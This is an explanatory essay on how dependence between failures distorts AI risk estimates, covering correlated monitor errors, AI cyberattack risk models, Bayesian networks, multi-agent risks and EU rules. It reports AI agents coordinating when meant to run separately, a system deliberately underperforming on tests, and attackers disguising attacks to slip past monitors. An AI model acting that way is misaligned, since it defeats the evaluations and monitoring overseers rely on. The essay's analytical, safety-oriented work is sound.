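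Monitors are more likely to fail together when attackers seek out the cases that are hard to catch. Suppose two monitors each miss half of all disguised attacks, independently of each other, and catch all other attacks. If a tenth of attacks are disguised, 2.5% of attacks get past both monitors. If attackers notice and start disguising every attack, 25% will. A correlation between monitors' errors measured on ordinary questions may therefore be a poor guide to how the monitors perform against attackers.

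The best remedy depends on why the failures are correlated. If two monitors share a blind spot because of their training, replacing one with a different kind of model could help. If the attack leaves too little evidence for any model to recognise, limiting what the AI system can do might be a better safeguard. Asking the same model again is unlikely to help in either case. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, one model's repeated estimates were almost independent for any given question, but their errors had a correlation of 0.91 across questions.

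The effective number also cannot replace a direct estimate of joint failure. Suppose ten safeguards each fail a tenth of the time and form two independent groups of five, and that the safeguards in each group always fail together. The average correlation is 0.44, the effective number is two, and all ten fail together 1% of the time. Suppose instead that all ten succeed or fail together in 44% of situations and independently in the rest. The average correlation and the effective number are the same, but all ten fail together 4.4% of the time.

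Estimates like these also assume that systems meant to work separately will do so. That assumption failed in an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, when AI agents that were supposed to run separately communicated and coordinated with one another, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

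## Risk models for advanced AI

AI companies manage severe risks mainly by testing what their systems can do and adding safeguards if a system shows a dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting security flaws. Risk also depends on how many criminals would use the ability, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do, which these tests do not measure. Several research groups are trying to estimate these things by adapting PRA. Like the engineers who modelled pumps, they have to decide how much the parts of their models depend on one another.

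*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the standard method needs changing. An engineer can divide a power system into generators, lines and transformers with known failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network in this way. An AI system may also fail in ways that its designers did not foresee.

Their framework therefore starts from a taxonomy of "aspects" instead of components. These include the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (such as the tools it can use) and the areas of society it could affect. Assessors trace pathways forward from an aspect to the harm it could cause, and backward from a harm to the aspects that would make it possible. Because there are few past failures to count, assessors estimate likelihood and severity in bands that span orders of magnitude, and write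 down the assumptions behind each estimate.

For a single pathway, they suggest the formula

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse}).$$

The second and third terms are conditional probabilities, so multiplying them does not assume independence. But multiplying compounds the uncertainty, so if each term could lie anywhere in a tenfold range, the product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range. The formula also covers only one pathway, and two pathways that rely on the same capability are likely to become dangerous together.

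### Nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a more numerical approach. They choose a set of detailed scenarios and calculate the risk of each by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a success causes. They break the chance of success down by step, such as getting into a network and then stealing data.

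Experts first help set these quantities assuming attackers get no useful assistance from AI. They then estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular task from a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. Each expert gives a best guess and a range. A computer then uses Monte Carlo simulation, drawing values from these ranges many times, to produce a distribution of annual damage.

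*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states. In seven of the nine, the expected damage was higher with the best AI systems of late 2025 than without AI.

They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and the details of the study support this advice. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine attacks, ransomware aimed at small companies, and that model alone required about 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight, a language model simulated five experts. Both groups estimated the ransomware risk, and the human experts expected a much larger increase, in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also tended to give narrower ranges than those used for the scenarios without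 AI, which helps explain why AI seemed to reduce the risk in two scenarios.

The opinions one language model gives in five different roles are not independent. If their errors were as closely correlated as those of the copies in the forecasting study described earlier, the five opinions would be equivalent to those of about 1.3 independent experts.

### Five steps and one capability

Suppose an attack succeeds only if an AI system gets the attacker through five steps. An analyst does not know how good the system is, and thinks that the chance of success at each step is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, an average of 0.5. If the steps vary independently, the average chance that the whole attack succeeds is

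$$0.5^5 \approx 0.03.$$

If one underlying capability sets all five chances, they are either all 0.9 or all 0.1, and the average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.9^5 + 0.1^5\right) \approx 0.30.$$

The average for each step is the same in both cases, but the second risk is more than nine times the first.

An analyst can reach the second answer by multiplying conditional probabilities. The first step has a 50% chance of success. Success there is evidence that the system is capable, so the chance of success at the second step rises from 50% to 82%, then to 89% at the third and about 90% at each of the last two. Multiplying these five figures gives 30%.

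Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, given success at the previous step and a particular benchmark score. This gives the right answer if experts take success at the previous step to mean that every earlier step succeeded too. If they consider only the previous step, they will put each of the last four steps at 82%, and the overall chance of success will come to 23%.

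A benchmark score gives some information about how capable the system is, but nobody knows quite what a score on test problems means for real attacks. This uncertainty affects every step at once. If the score measured capability exactly, the steps would be conditionally independent given the score, and the analyst could safely multiply their probabilities.

The simulation captures some of it by taking all the values in each run from the same expert. If one expert says 0.9 for every step and another says 0.1, the average over many runs is 30%. If a single expert is unsure and gives the same wide range for every step, the average falls to 3%, because the simulation draws each step's value separately. The method therefore accounts for disagreement between experts better than for one expert's doubts about the system as a whole.

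Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that their models do not directly connect the number of attackers to the chance of success, even though more people will probably attempt an attack that usually works. Suppose AI turns out either to matter little, so that 10 attackers each succeed 1% of the time, or to matter a lot, so that 100 attackers each succeed 10% of the time. If the two cases are equally likely and each attacker tries once, the expected number of successful attacks is about 5, but multiplying the average number of attackers by the average chance of success gives about 3.

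Assuming independence can also overstate the danger, as it did for a plant that needs both its pumps. When an attacker can use either of two routes, the method treats the routes as independent unless they share steps. If each route's chance of working is again either 0.9 or 0.1, at least one route works 75% of the time on average when the two chances vary independently, but only 59% of the time when one capability determines both.

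### Forty-five pairs

In a 2026 paper on open problems in AI risk modelling, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume their parameters are independent, and that this is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. People who worked on each of the proposals described here co-wrote the paper, so the criticism comes from people who build the models. It is a little harsh on the models' use of conditional estimates, but it applies to much else in them.

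Estimating the dependence between parameters is hard, partly because going from five parameters to ten raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45. Jackson and colleagues warn that modelling these links can introduce new quantities so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of modelling the links.

A shared factor avoids most of this work, as it did for mortgages. In the five-step example, the analyst only has to judge how likely it is that one capability sets all five chances. If that probability is one in four, and the steps otherwise vary independently, the average chance of a successful attack is about 10%. If it is three in four, the average is about 23%. Even a very rough guess about dependence is therefore likely to give a more accurate estimate than the 3% that comes from ignoring it.

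The same reasoning applies to errors that affect every scenario. Testers may miss some of what an AI system can do, or the system may deliberately do badly on a test. Either would make all nine cyberattack models too optimistic at once. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to influence the results more than any other parameter once analysts include it.

### Bayesian networks and feedback loops

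A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. For the five-step attack, an analyst could draw an arrow from "the system is highly capable" to each of the steps. The network would need 11 probabilities, one for the capability and two for each step.

Analysts can also use the network to update their estimates when they get new evidence. If testers see the system succeed at the first step, the probability that it is highly capable rises from 50% to 90%, and the probability that it will complete the other four steps rises from 33% to 59%.

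Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks to represent their scenarios, but mainly to calculate whether an attack succeeds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses the networks to represent a wider system, with phishing as a case study. It includes defences as well as attackers' abilities, so it can represent a defence that weakens several kinds of attack at once. The aim is to determine whether the risk has crossed a threshold that should trigger a response, such as pausing a system's release.

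The tables can become very large. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. There is little data on AI-enabled attacks, so experts have to supply many of these numbers.

A standard Bayesian network also cannot contain a loop. Better phishing emails might lead companies to install better filters, which would lead attackers to change their emails again. An analyst can represent this by copying the network for each month, with arrows from one month to the next. A network of 20 events then becomes one of 240 events over a year, and someone has to estimate how quickly each side responds. The nine cyberattack models leave out defenders' responses, on the grounds that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. That may be reasonable for a few months but is harder to defend over several years.

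### Harms that build up and systems that interact

Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse risks that spread through cascades over time, such as labour market disruption. Some critics think these risks could be among the most serious.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by an uncontrollable AI system, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, harms such as manipulation, surveillance, loss of trust and economic instability gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse.

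Suppose a major crisis has a one-in-1,000 chance of ending in collapse, and each of five AI-related harms alone would double that chance. An analyst who studied the harms one at a time would find that each adds one in 1,000, and might conclude that together they raise the chance to six in 1,000. That is correct if the effects add, but if they multiply, the chance is 32 in 1,000. Kasirzadeh's scenario shows how such harms could reinforce one another, but it does not provide the evidence needed to determine whether their effects add or multiply.

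Other critics focus on interactions between AI systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, describes three ways that groups of AI systems can go wrong. They can fail to coordinate despite sharing a goal, come into conflict, or cooperate in ways that people do not want. OpenAI's agents cooperated in unwanted ways in the July 2026 evaluation.

Very simple programs can also cause problems when they interact. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon let software set their prices for a book about flies. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the rival's, and the other at about 1.27 times. Each rule is harmless alone, but together they raised both prices by about 27% a round, until one passed $23 million.

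Assessing either program alone would have missed this, but anyone who had both rules could have predicted it by multiplying two numbers. Advanced AI systems are harder to assess because they do not follow short, fixed rules. Analysts can still test them in groups, which would reveal at least some of the interactions that separate tests cannot.

STPA also searches for interactions, by looking for unsafe commands in a control structure. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius tried it on a published outline of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The outline was for a hypothetical AI agent working inside an AI company that might leak sensitive information. Mylius listed unsafe commands, worked out how some could arise, and found causes that a less structured analysis might miss. He recommends STPA as a supplement to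 existing safety methods. This fits STPA's record on other software, where evidence that it prevents more accidents is also lacking.

### The European duty and published examples

Risk modelling is becoming a regulatory matter as well as a research topic. The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most advanced systems who sign its safety chapter agree to model the pathways by which each systemic risk they identify could lead to harm, and to estimate how probable and severe that harm is. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

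The Code calls for methods that are at least "state of the art" but does not define the term, and Jackson and colleagues say there is no consensus on what it means. Estimates need not be numerical, so a rating such as "moderate" can be enough. Companies therefore have a lot of freedom in how they treat dependence. They give their full reports to the EU's AI Office. They only have to publish summaries, and only where these are needed to deal with the risks, so outsiders may find it hard to check what they did.

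Few detailed risk models are public. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* points out the lack of such models for cyberattacks and offers one for worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. The model covers worms that destroy data, like WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017.

In a related analysis, researchers at Google DeepMind used records of over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. According to Murray and colleagues, the researchers looked for steps that take up at least a tenth of an attacker's total resources and measured how much AI reduces the resources those steps require. This shows where AI would help attackers most, but not how many attacks would follow.

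### One detailed model or several simple ones

A detailed model can show which step of an attack is the bottleneck, and experts may find a narrow question easier to answer than a broad one. But Murray and colleagues warn that splitting a step into smaller parts can make the estimate worse. The analyst may leave out a route that an expert judging the whole step would have considered. Different experts may also imagine different routes, so their combined answers may describe an attack that could not happen.

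Errors can also build up across steps. If experts put the chance of success 20% too high at every step, the estimate for the whole attack is about 2.5 times too high with five steps and 13 times too high with fourteen. If the errors are independent and just as likely to be too low, they partly cancel, and the typical error is a factor of about 1.5 for five steps and 2 for fourteen. Splitting an attack into more steps therefore adds the most error when the same mistake affects every estimate, as it would if experts misunderstood what a benchmark score means.

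The workshop's participants doubted that extra complexity is worthwhile when data are poor. They increasingly favoured using several models with different assumptions, reasoning that agreement between models gives more reason for confidence and disagreement shows which assumptions matter. Jackson and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where forecasters combine models and give more weight to those that have predicted best. But nobody knows which models of AI catastrophe predict best, which seriously weakens the comparison. Models that use the same benchmarks and experts can also agree because they share a mistake.

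Jackson and colleagues suggest that models can be useful if they agree on which safety measure is best, even when they disagree about the size of the risk. This is often true, but dependence can change the ranking of measures as well as the estimated risk. Suppose one measure cuts the probability that the AI system is highly capable from 50% to 25%, and another blocks 60% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed at one of the five steps.

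| Measure | Chance of a successful attack if steps vary independently | Chance if one capability sets them all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 30% |
| Halve the probability of high capability | 0.2% | 15% |
| Block 60% of successes at one step | 1.3% | 12% |

The first measure looks much better if the steps vary independently, because it then reduces the probability of high capability separately at each step. If the steps do not vary independently, it looks slightly worse. Two models that both assumed independence would give the same wrong answer. Running one simple model under both assumptions would reveal the problem with little effort, and would be more useful than adding steps to a model that uses only one assumption.

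How good a model needs to be also depends on its intended use. Jackson and colleagues say that many current models may in effect give lower bounds on the total risk, because any set of scenarios leaves some out. A lower bound may be enough to show that a danger deserves attention, but not that a system is safe to release. The result is reliable as a lower bound only if the estimates for the included scenarios are not too high. The nine cyberattack models also set the chance of success by unlisted routes to zero, so completeness uncertainty affects each scenario as well as the whole set.

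No catastrophe of the kind these models describe has happened, so nobody can compare their predictions with outcomes. A comparison is possible for common crimes such as ransomware attacks, which one of Murray and colleagues' models predicts will become much more frequent once AI systems can solve every task in one of the benchmarks. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice, although AI and crime are both changing so quickly that it will be hard to tell how much of it AI caused.

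Researchers can also test parts of a model in experiments, for instance by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers. But if they tested each of the five steps with a different AI system, they would see success about half the time at every step, whether the true risk was 3% or 30%. To tell the two apart, they would have to follow the same system through the whole attack. The UK's AI Security Institute already runs tests closer to this in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI system has to break into.
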